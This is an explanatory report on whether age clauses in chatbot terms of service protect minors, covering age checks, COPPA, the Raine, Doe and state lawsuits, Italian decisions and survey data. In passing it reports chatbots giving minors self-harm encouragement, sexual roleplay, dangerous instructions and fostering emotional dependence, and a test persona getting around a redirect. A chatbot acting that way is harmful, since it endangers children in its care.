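# Age restrictions in chatbot terms of service as a safety control

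## What an age clause is and how it is meant to protect minors

An age clause is the sentence in a chatbot's terms of service (the company's conditions for using the product) that sets a minimum age for users. Most companies that offer a chatbot to the public include one, and the minimum is usually 13 or 18. At sign-up, the company typically asks new users to enter a birth date or confirm that they are old enough, and in the simplest arrangement it does nothing further.

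In one survey, 67% of 9- to 17-year-olds had used an AI chatbot, and 40% of the whole age group mentioned ChatGPT, whose minimum age is 13. The survey is cited in *ChatGPT for Teens*, a 2026 assessment by Common Sense Media, an American non-profit that reviews technology for families.

The terms are a contract between the company and the user. Under Anthropic's *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025), which cover the chatbot Claude, a person accepts the contract by accessing the service. OpenAI's *Terms of Use* (2026), which cover ChatGPT, work the same way. They also require accurate registration details, so a 12-year-old who signs up as a 20-year-old breaks both the age rule and the accuracy rule. OpenAI may then suspend or delete the account, but it has to discover the violation first.

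That condition applies to everything in the terms. *Regulatory gray areas of LLM Terms* (2026), a study of the rules chatbot companies set for their users, gives an example unrelated to sign-up. From late December 2025, people used the chatbot Grok to make at least 20,000 images that broke its terms, although its developer, xAI, had said it would suspend users who did this.

### Minimum ages at the main services

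Thirteen is the most common minimum age, which comes from an American law on children's data. The companies differ more in what they ask of parents. OpenAI requires a parent's or guardian's permission for anyone under 18, and its *Europe Terms of Use* add that the minor must ask the parent to read the terms too. SpaceXSI's *Terms of Service* (2026), which now govern Grok, set stricter written requirements: the parent of a 13- to 17-year-old must give permission and personally agree to the terms, and is responsible for everything the teenager does with the service. DeepSeek (2026), the Chinese developer of the chatbot of the same name, describes its services as "primarily intended for adults" and tells anyone under 18 to read the terms with a guardian and get the guardian's consent. It sets no fixed minimum age, so its terms, read literally, allow a ten-year-old to use the chatbot with a guardian's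 consent.

The minimum age varies with local law. Google lets people manage their own Google Account from 13 in most countries, but from 14 in South Korea and Austria, 15 in Vietnam and the Czech Republic, and 16 in Bulgaria and Croatia. Its chatbot, Gemini, has a minimum age of 13 or "the applicable age in your country". The minimum age in the terms for Microsoft's chatbot, Copilot, is usually 13 but sometimes 18 or older, depending on the country (Microsoft, 2025).

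Meta AI is a slightly different case, because many teenagers never sign up for it. Common Sense Media's *Meta AI* notes that anyone who uses Instagram, WhatsApp or Facebook already has the chatbot inside the app. The *Meta AI* guide from the eSafety Commissioner, Australia's online safety regulator, lists the minimum age as 13, "according to Meta AI", and Meta refers to users between 13 and 18 as teens.

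| Service | Minimum age | Conditions for minors | Date of terms or guidance |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT (OpenAI) | 13, or the country's minimum age | Parent's or guardian's permission under 18 | 1 January 2026 |
| Claude (Anthropic) | 18, or the local minimum if higher | Minors not admitted | 8 October 2025 |
| Gemini (Google) | 13, or the country's applicable age; 18 with a work account | Below that age, a parent must switch Gemini on | Undated help pages |
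| Meta AI (eSafety Commissioner) | 13 | Some sharing features unavailable to teens in Tennessee and Puerto Rico | Undated guide |
| Copilot (Microsoft) | 13, higher in some countries | Some features may be limited under 18 | Terms of 24 October 2025; guidance for the app version of August 2026 |
| Grok (SpaceXSI) | 13, or the country's minimum age | For ages 13 to 17, a parent must give permission and agree to the terms | 27 October 2026 |
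| DeepSeek (DeepSeek) | No fixed minimum | Guardian's consent under 18 | 27 March 2026 |

The same chatbot can fall under more than one set of terms. SpaceXSI's terms do not apply to Grok on the social network X, where the user agrees to X's terms instead. Company guidance can also be confusing. On one help page, Google tells parents how to turn off Gemini for a child under 13 and also says that accounts under Family Link, its parental control app, still cannot use the Gemini website.

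### Children below the minimum and minors whom the service admits

An age clause bars children below a minimum age from a service and allows older minors to use it. Claude bars everyone under 18. At services with a minimum of 13, a 15-year-old is a legitimate user, and even perfect enforcement of the minimum would not change what that user sees.

SpaceXSI allows 13-year-olds to use Grok, but warns in its terms that the chatbot may respond with "sexual situations, or violence" if users choose certain features or write suggestively. Common Sense Media's *Grok and @grok on X* describes the service's companion characters, some explicitly designed for romantic or sexual interaction.

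The safeguards between admitted minors and such material are parental permission and any restrictions the company applies to accounts it believes belong to minors. The permission is often nominal. OpenAI's terms require it but don't specify how a parent gives it. ChatGPT lets a parent link an account to a teenager's, but this is optional, and Common Sense Media's testers used ChatGPT as 17-year-olds with no parent linked. Grok's permission rule "isn't enforced", according to Common Sense Media's *Grok by xAI*, and a child needs only a self-reported birth date to get in.

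Google's arrangement for younger children is stricter than ChatGPT's for a 15-year-old, who needs a permission that nobody checks. A child under 13 can use Gemini only through a supervised account, and only after a parent has switched on access in Family Link. Google then emails the parent when the child first activates the app. Google does not offer this arrangement in the European Economic Area, Switzerland or the United Kingdom. A parent's consent does not make the outputs suitable, though. Common Sense Media's *Gemini Under 13* found that the supervised version still produced material that younger children are not ready for, and Google warns parents that its filters are "not perfect".

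### The outputs at issue

The main concerns about minors include sexual content, such as roleplay in which the chatbot plays a partner, and encouragement of self-harm or disordered eating. *ChatGPT for Teens* used personas to test for such encouragement. "Priya", aged 13, asks how to cut herself more deeply. When the chatbot redirects her, she says the question is for a school project, and then asks about kitchen knives instead. "Vivian", aged 17, wants support for a 1,400-calorie diet and mentions that she has been fainting. A chatbot can fail these users by giving them what they ask for or by omitting help they need. After OpenAI introduced its version for teenagers in August 2026, ChatGPT missed more than one in four of the crisis referrals that child psychiatrists had judged necessary.

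Chatbots can also give minors dangerous instructions. Common Sense Media reports that Grok gave detailed explanations of dangerous ideas in answers that were supposedly suitable for children. OpenAI's list of content to reduce for teenagers includes viral challenges that could push them towards risky behaviour.

The fourth, emotional dependence, is harder to trace to any one message. Another test persona, 14-year-old "Amara", tells ChatGPT that it has to stand in for a real person because no one else is there for her. A warm reply may look harmless by itself, but the concern is that many such replies add up, and a filter that judges replies one at a time is poorly suited to catching this. Keeping the child off the service would prevent dependence on that service. Companies that admit minors rely on how the chatbot talks. Google has filters meant to stop Gemini from claiming to be a person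 or to have feelings, and it advises parents to explain that Gemini is not someone to confide in.

### Forms of age assurance

Age assurance means any method of finding out a user's age or age band. These methods rely on different evidence, so some make it harder than others for a child to pass as an adult.

In the weakest method, *self-declaration*, the user states an age or birth date, or ticks a box, and nobody checks the answer. Microsoft tells Copilot users that they must give their real birthday if asked, but this instruction provides no evidence of their age.

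*Age prediction*, also called age inference, is a model's estimate of a user's age from account data and behaviour, such as what the user chats about and at what times of day. Users don't have to submit any extra information, and the estimate can flag a false birth date. It needs some activity to work from, so it is of little use at sign-up.

*Facial age estimation* uses a model to estimate a person's age from a photo or video of their face, without identifying them. A child can no longer pass just by typing a false birth year, but the estimate can be wrong because a 17-year-old can look much like a 19-year-old.

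*Age verification*, the strongest form of age check, establishes age from an authoritative record, such as a passport. A reliable check also confirms that the record belongs to the person presenting it, since a child might otherwise use a parent's document. Persona, the outside company that checks ages for ChatGPT, compares the photo on the ID with a live selfie.

An *age signal* is an age band that a phone's operating system or app store passes to an app. It has no fixed place in this order because it is only as reliable as the information the phone or store started with. If a child typed in the birth date, the signal only passes on that self-declaration.

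Anthropic and OpenAI use the word "verification" loosely. Anthropic's *Age assurance on Claude* lists facial age estimation among the accepted "age verification methods", and OpenAI counts a selfie as a way to "verify your age". A "verified" user may therefore not have shown any record of their age.

Any of these methods can produce two kinds of error. A *false pass* occurs when the service treats a minor as an adult, and a *false block* occurs when it treats an adult as a minor. Some sources call a false pass a false positive, which is confusing because in a system built to detect minors, a false positive would be a false block.

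### The steps from clause to reduced exposure

Writing a minimum age into a contract does not change what a chatbot produces. The clause can reduce a minor's exposure only through what people do about it:

1. The minor, or a parent, knows the rule and follows it, so the minor never opens an account.
2. Failing that, the minor answers the sign-up question truthfully.
3. Failing that, the company later works out that the user is probably a minor.
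4. After step 2 or 3, the company refuses the user or supplies a *teen mode*, a restricted version of the chatbot.

Claude and ChatGPT carry out the later steps differently. New Claude users must confirm that they are 18 or over. If Anthropic later detects signs that a user is a minor, it disables the account and emails a link to Yoti, an age-checking company. The user can take a selfie, photograph an ID document or share proof of age from Yoti's app, and Anthropic restores the account if they pass. ChatGPT puts users who give an age between 13 and 17 in teen mode from the start. It can move other accounts there later based on an age prediction, as OpenAI's *Age prediction in ChatGPT* explains. Adults wrongly placed in teen mode can have the restrictions lifted by checking their age with Persona. They keep their accounts in the meantime, with some content and features restricted, whereas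 adults wrongly flagged on Claude lose all access until the check is done.

ChatGPT's age prediction estimates whether a user is under 18, not whether they are under 13. According to OpenAI's description, a ten-year-old who had claimed to be 30 would, if detected as a minor, get the version built for teenagers, even though the terms bar ten-year-olds from using ChatGPT.

Both systems apply their strong checks last, and mainly to people the company already suspects of being minors. A child who claims to be an adult and arouses no suspicion never faces them. Common Sense Media's testers registered ChatGPT accounts with ages from 13 to 19, and ChatGPT never asked them to verify an age. The accounts registered as adult did not move to teen mode over many days of testing, even when testers told the chatbot that they were 13 and it acknowledged this. This shows that plainly stating an age in the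 chat may not be enough to trigger step 3. The result does not give the detection rate for real users, because these were test accounts rather than a child's account with months of history.

A little arithmetic shows how the steps combine. Take all the minors who would use the adult version of a chatbot if there were no age clause. Let *a* be the share who stay away because of the clause, *t* the share of the rest who give their true age, and *d* the share of those who lie whom the company later detects. The share who remain in the adult version is then

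(1 − *a*)(1 − *t*)(1 − *d*).

Suppose, for illustration, that one minor in ten stays away, half of the others answer truthfully, and the company detects half of those who lie. Then 22.5% of the original group still have the adult version, compared with 45% if the company detects no one. The clause and its sign-up question influence only the share who stay away (*a*) and the share who answer truthfully (*t*), while the detection rate (*d*) depends on a separate system that the company has to build and run.

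If the company refuses the minors it identifies, their exposure on that service falls to zero. If it gives them a teen mode that lets through a fraction *r* of the harmful outputs, the exposure that remains, as a share of what there would have been without the clause, is

(1 − *a*)[(1 − *t*)(1 − *d*) + *r*(*t* + (1 − *t*)*d*)].

With *r* at one quarter and the other figures as before, that comes to about 39%. Refusal looks better by this measure, but the calculation covers only one service, and a teenager whom Claude turns away can open Grok. The formula also assumes immediate detection, but a minor may spend weeks in the adult version before being detected.

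Some people can use a chatbot without going through these steps. According to Google's *Use Gemini Apps*, people on some devices can ask Gemini questions and generate simple text without signing in. SpaceXSI's terms also allow people to use Grok without logging in where that option is available. When a user has no account, the company has no birth date on file and no account history from which to predict the user's age. Microsoft addresses this in its Copilot terms by reserving the right to limit features for users who have not logged in, as it does for users under 18.

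## What an age clause does in law

An age clause can be useful to a company even if every child ignores it. In the United States, it affects what the law treats the company as knowing about its users. This effect comes from a law on children's data that has shaped sign-up pages since 2000. The clause also gives the company a term to cite when a family sues, though courts have barely tested this use in chatbot cases.

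### COPPA and the age of 13

Congress passed the Children's Online Privacy Protection Act (COPPA) in 1998 to protect children under 13. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the American consumer protection agency, writes the detailed rule under the act and enforces it alongside state attorneys general. A company with duties under COPPA must notify a parent and get verifiable consent before it collects a child's personal information. Personal information includes names, photos and recordings of the child's voice, all of which children give to chatbots. Penalties can exceed $50,000 per violation.

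Whether a company has these duties depends on its audience and on what it knows:

1. If a service is directed to children, the duties apply from the start. The FTC considers the subject matter, the use of animated characters, the advertising and evidence of who actually uses the service, among other things.
2. If a service is directed to children but they are not its main audience, the company may first ask each visitor's age in a neutral way. It then owes the duties only to those under 13.
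3. If a service is for a general audience, the duties begin only when the company has *actual knowledge* that it is collecting information from a child under 13. It does not have to investigate anyone's age.

The companies that run the main chatbots present them as general-audience services. A minimum age of 13 supports that position, though the FTC also looks at the service itself.

The clause is more useful to the company when combined with the sign-up question. Suppose a ten-year-old opens an account. If she gives her real birth date, the company knows she is ten and must either refuse her or contact a parent. If she claims to be 20, the company records her as an adult and may rely on that record until it learns otherwise. Either way, the company avoids knowingly serving a child without a parent's consent, but in the second case the child is still using the chatbot.

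A company that asks users their age and then ignores the answer is in a much worse legal position than one that never asks. In 2014 the review site Yelp paid $450,000 to settle FTC allegations that its app had accepted registrations from people whose birth dates showed that they were under 13. A company can also limit its risk by asking once, turning away anyone who admits to being too young, and not checking further. If it searches for under-age accounts, it may find children to whom it then owes legal duties.

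It is an open question whether a company gains actual knowledge of a child's age when she types "I'm 11" to its chatbot. The FTC has advised that a company may lack actual knowledge if a child announces her age in a post that nobody at the company sees, but may have it if the company monitors posts or someone alerts it. That advice suits a chat room with human moderators, but a chatbot's software processes every message, and often no employee reads any of them.

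Even full compliance with COPPA would do little about harmful outputs, because the act regulates data. A parent's consent allows the company to collect a nine-year-old's messages but does not affect how the chatbot replies. The act no longer applies once the child turns 13.

### The amended rule and the FTC's position on age checks

The FTC published an amended COPPA rule in April 2025 and gave companies until 22 April 2026 to comply with most of it. Companies now need separate parental consent to disclose a child's information to third parties, unless the disclosure is integral to the service. The FTC said that disclosure for training AI is not integral. Companies may not keep children's data indefinitely, and the definition of personal information now includes biometric identifiers such as face templates.

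These changes make it more expensive for a company to serve users it knows are children. However, the FTC kept the actual knowledge test and declined to extend it to what a company should have known. The amendments therefore better protect children whom a company has identified, but if anything they also give it more reason not to identify them.

The act also created an obstacle for companies that wanted to check users' ages. A facial scan or an identity document is itself personal information, and a company might collect it from a ten-year-old before a parent had consented. In February 2026 the FTC issued a policy statement saying it would not bring COPPA cases against general-audience or mixed-audience services that collect information solely to determine a user's age, provided they meet conditions such as using it for nothing else and deleting it promptly.

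The statement makes checking ages less risky, but if a check shows that a user is 11, the company still has actual knowledge and the ordinary duties that follow from it. The statement describes only how the FTC will use its own discretion, so it does not bind state attorneys general. Duties to check age come from other statutes, which a later section covers.

### Contracts with minors

The terms of service are a contract, and American law usually makes a minor's contract *voidable*. The minor can cancel, or "disaffirm", it before turning 18 or within a reasonable time afterwards, but an adult or company on the other side is bound unless the minor cancels. Contracts for necessities such as food are one exception. In many states, including California, a minor who lied about being an adult can still disaffirm, though some states restrict this or make the minor pay compensation.

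A company therefore cannot count on holding a 15-year-old to promises in its terms, including the promise that a parent has agreed. This removes much of the age clause's value as legal protection for the company. The company can still use the clause as a ground for refusing service or closing the account, because neither requires an enforceable promise from the child.

A *void* contract never had legal effect, so nobody has to cancel it. California's Family Code makes a few kinds of minors' contracts void. Whether terms are void or only voidable matters in a large lawsuit, because each minor has to disaffirm voidable terms, and one who keeps using the service may lose the right to disaffirm.

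### The terms as a defence in *Raine*

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, died by suicide in April 2025 after months of conversations with ChatGPT. His parents, Matthew and Maria Raine, sued OpenAI that August. Their *Complaint* contains seven claims, including defective design, failure to warn, negligence and wrongful death, but none for breach of contract.

OpenAI nonetheless relied on the contract in its answer. It attributed the harm partly to "unforeseeable use, and/or improper use" of ChatGPT, according to techyes' *Openai chatgpt lawsuit parental controls tos*, which relays reporting by NBC News. The company cited terms that bar teenagers from using the service without a parent's or guardian's consent and that forbid users to bypass safeguards or use ChatGPT for suicide or self-harm. It also invoked Section 230, a federal law that protects online services from some liability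 for content that others provide.

The age term looks like the weaker part of this defence. Adam's parents are suing partly for their own loss, and they did not accept the terms just because their son used ChatGPT. Under California law, misuse generally defeats a product liability claim only if the manufacturer could not reasonably have foreseen it. OpenAI allows users aged 13 and over and does not specify how a parent gives permission, so it would struggle to argue that it could not have foreseen a 16-year-old using ChatGPT without permission. The terms about safeguards and self-harm concern what the user did, and OpenAI could also raise them against an adult. A court might give those terms some weight when dividing fault, even if it gave the age term none.

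As of early December 2026, no court is known to have ruled on this defence. In February, Judge Stephen M. Murphy granted a petition to coordinate 12 cases against OpenAI and stayed them until a trial judge was assigned, as MLex's *OpenAI wrongful death lawsuits coordinated in California state court* (2026) reports. *Raine* is among them. Murphy recommended San Francisco for the coordinated cases but did not decide whether the terms protect OpenAI.

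### The claim in *Doe* that the terms are void

A more direct challenge to the terms came on 13 October 2026, when a mother suing as Jane Doe filed a proposed class action against OpenAI in federal court in California. She sued on behalf of her two children in Hawaii, aged 12 and 16, who both started using ChatGPT early that year. According to *Hawaii Mother Sues OpenAI Over Children's Data* (Maxwell, 2026), the girl allegedly first asked about dinner and homework and later uploaded selfies because she was worried about acne. Her brother allegedly asked for relationship advice and uploaded photos of himself and his surroundings.

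According to the complaint, as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Sued in Class Action Over Children's ChatGPT Data* (2026), a child can open an account by entering a name, claiming to be 13 or older and clicking "Continue". The plaintiffs allege that OpenAI does not communicate with parents or obtain their effective consent at any point in this process.

The plaintiffs' legal case rests on two California provisions. Under section 1568.5 of the Civil Code, a minor's statement that a parent has consented "shall not be considered to be consent". This bears directly on OpenAI's rule for 13- to 17-year-olds, because the plaintiffs say the child's click is the only evidence of permission the company collects. Section 6701 of the Family Code prevents a minor from delegating a power or making a contract about personal property that is not in the minor's immediate possession or control. Such contracts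 are void. The plaintiffs argue that if ChatGPT's terms are among them, the arbitration clause in those terms, which would send disputes to a private hearing instead of a court, is void too.

The plaintiffs also argue that the age a child typed makes no difference. The proposed class covers everyone in the United States who clicked "Continue" while under 18 and then gave ChatGPT any data, from November 2022 onwards. A false birth date helps the company under COPPA, because it leaves the company without actual knowledge that the user is a child, but it would not help under the plaintiffs' reading of section 6701.

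A precedent on section 6701 weighs against the plaintiffs, who call the application of these laws to an AI company "straightforward". In *C.M.D. v. Facebook*, minors argued that the section voided terms allowing Facebook to use their names and pictures in advertising. A federal court in California rejected the argument in 2014, and an appeals court agreed in 2015. The appeals court also held that the minors had shown they intended to keep the contract by continuing to use Facebook after they sued. The appeals court's decision does not bind later courts, and chatbot conversations may involve more intimate data than a profile picture. Still, the *Doe* plaintiffs have to explain why permission to use a child's data falls within section 6701 now when it did not then. The Civil Code argument avoids this problem because it concerns whether a parent consented.

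The plaintiffs want the court to declare the terms void and OpenAI's method of obtaining parental consent ineffective. They also want restitution and an equity stake in OpenAI or its cash value, divided according to how many tokens (units of text a model processes) each child contributed. A declaration on consent could force OpenAI to deal with parents directly, which the current clause does not require. Voiding the terms would not by itself keep any child off ChatGPT. When the suit was filed, Bot Mutiny reported that no court had ruled on the allegations and that OpenAI had not answered them.

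### The state suits

State attorneys general are using the stated minimum age as evidence against OpenAI. Florida sued first, on 1 June 2026, under its law against deceptive and unfair trade practices. The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) alleges that tens of thousands of Floridians under 13 use ChatGPT. It lists offering the product without parental consent or adequate age verification among the company's unfair practices.

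Some of Florida's allegations are hard to reconcile with other accounts. The state alleges that free ChatGPT has no gatekeeping and that only paying subscribers have to give an age, which nobody verifies. The *Doe* plaintiffs describe users having to say that they are at least 13. According to its documentation, OpenAI also runs age prediction on accounts. Florida's underlying point still holds, because a user can get through sign-up with a statement that nobody checks.

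Florida also argues that OpenAI has actual knowledge under COPPA because of "widespread reporting" that children under 13 use ChatGPT. The complaint cites research in which 9% of eight- and nine-year-olds were using AI chatbots. This stretches the test, because knowing that some users must be children is different from knowing that a particular account belongs to a child. A company can't meet its duty to contact a parent unless it knows which child is involved. If general awareness were enough, nearly every popular online service would have actual knowledge, and the act's separate treatment of general-audience services would mean little.

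The Florida court may never have to decide the point. The state expressly disclaims any federal claim and cites COPPA only as evidence of the public policy that OpenAI allegedly offends. It also argues that the terms are unconscionable, which in Florida requires both a lack of meaningful choice and unreasonable terms. The attorney general argues that children get take-it-or-leave-it terms with no realistic chance to bargain. The same is true of most adults, although a child is less likely to understand the terms. Among other remedies, Florida wants an order to stop OpenAI from collecting certain data from under-13s without parental consent, according to Bloomberg Law's *Florida Sues OpenAI, Sam Altman Over Chatbot Safety Concerns*.

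On 14 October 2026, the day after the *Doe* filing, Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia sued OpenAI in their own courts. Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, found large identical passages in the complaints, which the same outside lawyers worked on. The states mainly allege that OpenAI claimed its products were safe when they were harmful. They say the app's 12+ and 13+ age classifications, among other things, created a façade of safety. On this theory, an age classification tells parents that the product suits a child of that age, and the company can be liable if that is false. Iowa had earlier made a similar complaint about Instagram's age ratings in app stores.

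A company that writes "13 and over" may mean to exclude younger children, but a parent can reasonably read it as an assurance that the app is safe for a 13-year-old. The states would have to persuade a court that the age classification conveyed a claim about safety and that the claim was misleading, but they would not have to show that the clause failed to keep anyone out. A contract that only states a minimum age seems a weaker basis for this argument than an age rating on the page where a parent decides whether to install the app.

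The states' second allegation, which is closer to Florida's, is that OpenAI collects children's data without proper consent and does not take appropriate steps to find out whether users are children. *'OpenAI is hurting kids'* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the states also allege a public nuisance and want civil penalties, damages and court-ordered changes to ChatGPT. Similarly, the Kentucky Attorney General alleges in a suit against Character.AI, a service for chatting with invented characters, that the company lacks effective age verification to keep out children under 13.

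OpenAI disputes the states' allegations. According to Levy (2026), in *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults*, the company responded by repeating its age and permission rules and pointing to safeguards designed to reduce teenagers' exposure to self-harm, violence, eating disorders and explicit content. Repeating the rules does little to answer states that consider them ineffective. The safeguards are more relevant because they could make a 13+ classification accurate, if they work and teenagers receive them. Maxwell reports that OpenAI has also argued that suits against it could push teenagers towards AI services with fewer protections. No ruling on the merits is known in any of the nine state cases.

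### The Italian decisions

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation requires a company to have a legal basis for processing anyone's data and to take measures suited to the risks, including risks to children. European regulators can enforce this without proving actual knowledge in COPPA's sense. Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, has applied these requirements to two chatbots whose terms already set a minimum age.

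The first was Replika, a companion chatbot from the American company Luka. In February 2023 the Garante ordered Luka to stop processing Italian users' data. Luka's terms excluded children under 13 and required parental permission up to 18, but the company asked new users only for a name, an email address and a gender. The Garante also found that the service did not block users who said in conversation that they were minors. In April 2025 it fined Luka €5 million for several violations. It found, among other things, that Luka had no way to check age even though it claimed to exclude minors, and it considered the checks Luka had since introduced still inadequate.

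The Garante took similar action against OpenAI in March 2023, partly because the company limited ChatGPT to users aged 13 and over without checking anyone's age. In response to the order, OpenAI made ChatGPT unavailable in Italy. It restored the service about a month later, after it began asking Italian users to state their age, without requiring proof. In December 2024 the Garante announced a €15 million fine for several violations, including the lack of age verification. OpenAI appealed, and the Court of Rome annulled the fine in March 2026. The annulment does not establish that an age clause without an age check is enough under European law.

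## The age question at sign-up and how many children get past it

The age question that OpenAI added for Italian users is one of several forms in use. The wording varies, which affects how easy the question is to get past.

### How companies ask

The simplest age question is a tick box. New Claude users only have to confirm that they are 18 or over. The wording makes the required answer obvious, and a child can give a false one with a single click. If someone doesn't tick the box, the company can't tell whether they are nine or 17. This hardly matters to Anthropic, which turns both away, but a company with a teen mode has to tell them apart.

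If the sign-up form asks for a birth date, the company can refuse a 10-year-old, put a 15-year-old in teen mode and lift the restrictions once the stated age reaches 18. To pass as an adult, a child has to work out a birth year that is early enough, which might slow down a seven-year-old.

Regulators call an age question *neutral* if it does not hint at the answer that lets the user in. eSafety's *Behind the screen* (2025), a report on how eight social media services deal with young children, describes two ways to do this. The form can ask for a birth date without explaining the minimum age, or it can let users enter a birth date that makes them too young. A birth-date form is not neutral if, for example, its menu of years stops at 2013, because a child born in 2016 can see that their real birth year won't be accepted. Under the FTC's guidance on COPPA, a tick box for being over 12 is also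 not neutral.

An age question stays neutral for only one attempt. A ten-year-old who answers truthfully and is refused learns the rule, and can go back and enter another year. In August 2024, around a quarter of 8- to 17-year-olds told Ofcom, the British communications regulator, that they had changed the birth date on a social media profile since creating it. Ofcom's *Children’s User Age Wave 3* (2024) notes that some of them may have been describing the sign-up itself, when the platform refused their real age and they typed an older one.

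A company can make the second attempt harder by leaving a cookie in the browser, as the FTC suggests, or by recording the email address or the device. eSafety asked its eight services whether they used information from a banned account to stop the same under-13 from registering again. Discord, Reddit, TikTok, Twitch and YouTube did, but Facebook, Instagram and Snapchat did not. A child can get round a cookie by using a different browser, and blocking a family tablet after refusing a ten-year-old may also block her 15-year-old brother.

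A neutral age question with a retry block probably gets more true answers than a tick box, though no known published experiment has compared them on a chatbot. The consequences of answering truthfully may matter more than how the question is asked. A 16-year-old who gives their real age gets a restricted version of ChatGPT but is refused a Claude account, so teenagers have a stronger reason to lie to Anthropic. Companies also have mixed incentives to seek honest answers, because a ten-year-old who answers truthfully gives them "actual knowledge" that the user is a child, which triggers legal duties under COPPA.

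### Use without signing up

Only people who register see the age question. ChatGPT works without an account, as do Gemini and Grok in some settings. A child using somebody else's account doesn't see the question either. If a nine-year-old opens ChatGPT on her father's phone, even an accurate birth date on the account would give his age instead of hers.

On social media, this is the usual route for younger children. Of the Australian 8- to 12-year-olds who used any of the eight services in 2024, 54% used a parent's or carer's account, eSafety found, and 27% used at least one service with no account. Only 36% had an account of their own. (Children could belong to more than one of these groups.)

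There are no comparable figures for chatbots, but data on devices suggest that borrowed access is common there too. According to Common Sense Media's *AI Use by Tweens and Teens* (2026), 37% of 9- to 12-year-olds who use AI do so on a shared family device and 47% on a school computer or tablet. A better-worded sign-up question would not stop a child from using a chatbot in a browser where an adult is already logged in.

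### How many children use chatbots

*AI Use by Tweens and Teens* is the most complete recent source on American children. The polling firm SSRS surveyed 1,204 children aged 9 to 17 for Common Sense Media in March 2026. It recruited them through parents on a standing survey panel, and the children answered online.

| | Ages 9–12 | Ages 13–15 | Ages 16–17 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Have used an AI chatbot | 58% | 71% | 77% |
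| Have used AI summaries in search results | 67% | 80% | 80% |
| Chatbot users who had seen something they felt was not OK or not meant for their age | 16% | 13% | 21% |

More than half of the 9- to 12-year-olds, all of them below the usual minimum age of 13, had used a chatbot.

If the minimum age kept many younger children away from chatbots, chatbot use should rise more sharply after 12 than the use of AI tools that need no account. Search summaries are a fair comparison, because a child can see them just by typing into a search engine. Use of both rises by 13 percentage points between the youngest group and the middle one. This test is crude, because the margin of error is 3.8 points for the whole sample and larger for each age group, and children change in many ways around 13 that could affect their use of one tool more than the other. Still, a strong deterrent effect ought to be visible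 in figures like these, and the equal increases show no sign of one.

Across all ages, 17% of chatbot users had seen something they felt was not OK or not meant for their age, and 8% had seen such things more than once. Among users aged 9 to 12 the figure was 16%, or about 9% of all children that age, including those who have never used a chatbot. A third of the children who had seen such things had told a trusted adult about the most recent occasion, and 53% had not.

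Many children also take personal matters to AI. Of the 9- to 12-year-olds who used any form of AI, 42% had asked for information or advice about their health or body, and 29% had discussed their feelings or personal problems. Among children of all ages who had discussed their feelings, a quarter agreed that AI sometimes understands them better than most people do. Only 39% said a chatbot had ever told them where to find mental health support, although many of the others may not have needed it.

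In a second American survey, the Pew Research Center questioned 1,458 teenagers aged 13 to 17 in September and October 2025, also recruiting them through their parents. Pew's summary, reprinted as HispanicAd's *Teens, Social Media and AI Chatbots 2025* (2025), reports that 64% used chatbots and about three in ten did so daily. Ben's Bites' *A survey of 1,458 US teens* lists the figures by service: 59% used ChatGPT, 23% Gemini, 20% Meta AI, 14% Copilot and 9% Character.AI. *How Teens Use and View AI* (McClain, Anderson and colleagues, 2026) reports that schoolwork was among the main purposes, but that 12% had received emotional support from a chatbot. The four most popular of these services admit 13-year-olds, so most of this use did not break a minimum age rule. Pew's figures are therefore better evidence of how many teenagers depend on a service's restrictions for minors than of how many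 get past an age clause.

British figures are lower. Ofcom's *Children's online experiences research report* (May 2026) found that 56% of 8- to 17-year-olds had used AI, as had 66% of 16- and 17-year-olds. Of those who had used it, 11% had treated it as someone to talk to or "as a friend". The equivalent American figure for any use of AI is 86%, but Common Sense Media showed children a list of examples that included search summaries, so the gap may partly reflect how the question was asked. The research network EU Kids Online has studied 9- to 16-year-olds in 20 European countries. LSE's *New report underlines how AI is already a major part of childhood* (2026) describes children in those countries using generative AI for homework, finding information, social media and games.

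### What the surveys leave open

These figures don't measure how many children broke the rules. A nine-year-old counted in the 58% might have a supervised Gemini account that a parent switched on, use a chatbot in class with a teacher present, or have tried her mother's ChatGPT once. The survey asked whether children had ever used a chatbot, but did not establish whose account it was or what age anyone had entered.

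The same gap makes the 17% harder to interpret. The published results do not show whether the children who saw something unsuitable were using accounts with an adult birth date, accounts in teen mode or no account. If most were in teen mode, the restrictions would be at fault, but if most had claimed to be adults, the problem would be the sign-up question.

The 17% figure also relies on each child's own judgement. A ten-year-old may object to a swear word, while a 15-year-old with an eating disorder may be grateful for a dangerous diet plan. Children who are emotionally dependent on a chatbot would rarely report it when asked about things that were not OK, because they may like every message. The true rate of harmful output could be well above or below 17%.

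The results also depend on who answers. Parents had to agree before a child could take part, and some children may have had a parent nearby while they typed. The cumulative response rate, which includes everyone who declined to join the panel, was about 4%. Weighting corrects for differences in age, region, parents' education and similar traits, but it can't correct for children hiding something they know is against the rules.

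The largest gap in the evidence is that no study has compared chatbots that have an age clause with chatbots that don't. A company could produce good evidence by showing different sign-up questions to randomly chosen groups of new users and later checking the real ages of a sample from each group. No chatbot company is known to have published such a test.

### False ages on social media

Social media has a much longer record than chatbots, with the same minimum age of 13 and mostly the same unchecked question about age. *Why Parents Help Their Children Lie to Facebook About Age* (boyd, Hargittai and colleagues, 2011) reports a July 2011 survey of 1,007 American parents with children aged 10 to 14 at home. Facebook already barred under-13s, but 55% of parents of 12-year-olds said their child had an account, as did 32% of parents of 11-year-olds and 19% of parents of 10-year-olds.

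For a 2022 pilot study, a research firm asked British children about their social media profiles and the birth dates on them. About a third of 8- to 17-year-olds with a profile had one with an adult age, according to Ofcom's *A third of children have false social media age of 18+* (2022). Ofcom then changed the calculation to account for children who had corrected their age since signing up, so later figures are not comparable with the pilot's. Under the new method, the share with an adult profile was 22% in August 2023, 21% in early 2024 and 22% in August 2024.

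Ofcom's August 2024 survey round covered 1,709 children who used social media, and Ofcom could work out a profile age for 1,476. Among those with a profile, 17% of 8- to 12-year-olds, 26% of 13- to 15-year-olds and 28% of 16- and 17-year-olds had at least one that gave their age as 18 or over. Where a child had different ages on different services, Ofcom used the oldest. The share with an adult profile on any single service is therefore lower, ranging among 8- to 17-year-olds from 10% on Pinterest to 21% on Facebook and X. Ofcom regards its overall figures as minimum estimates, partly because some children will not admit in a survey to having lied.

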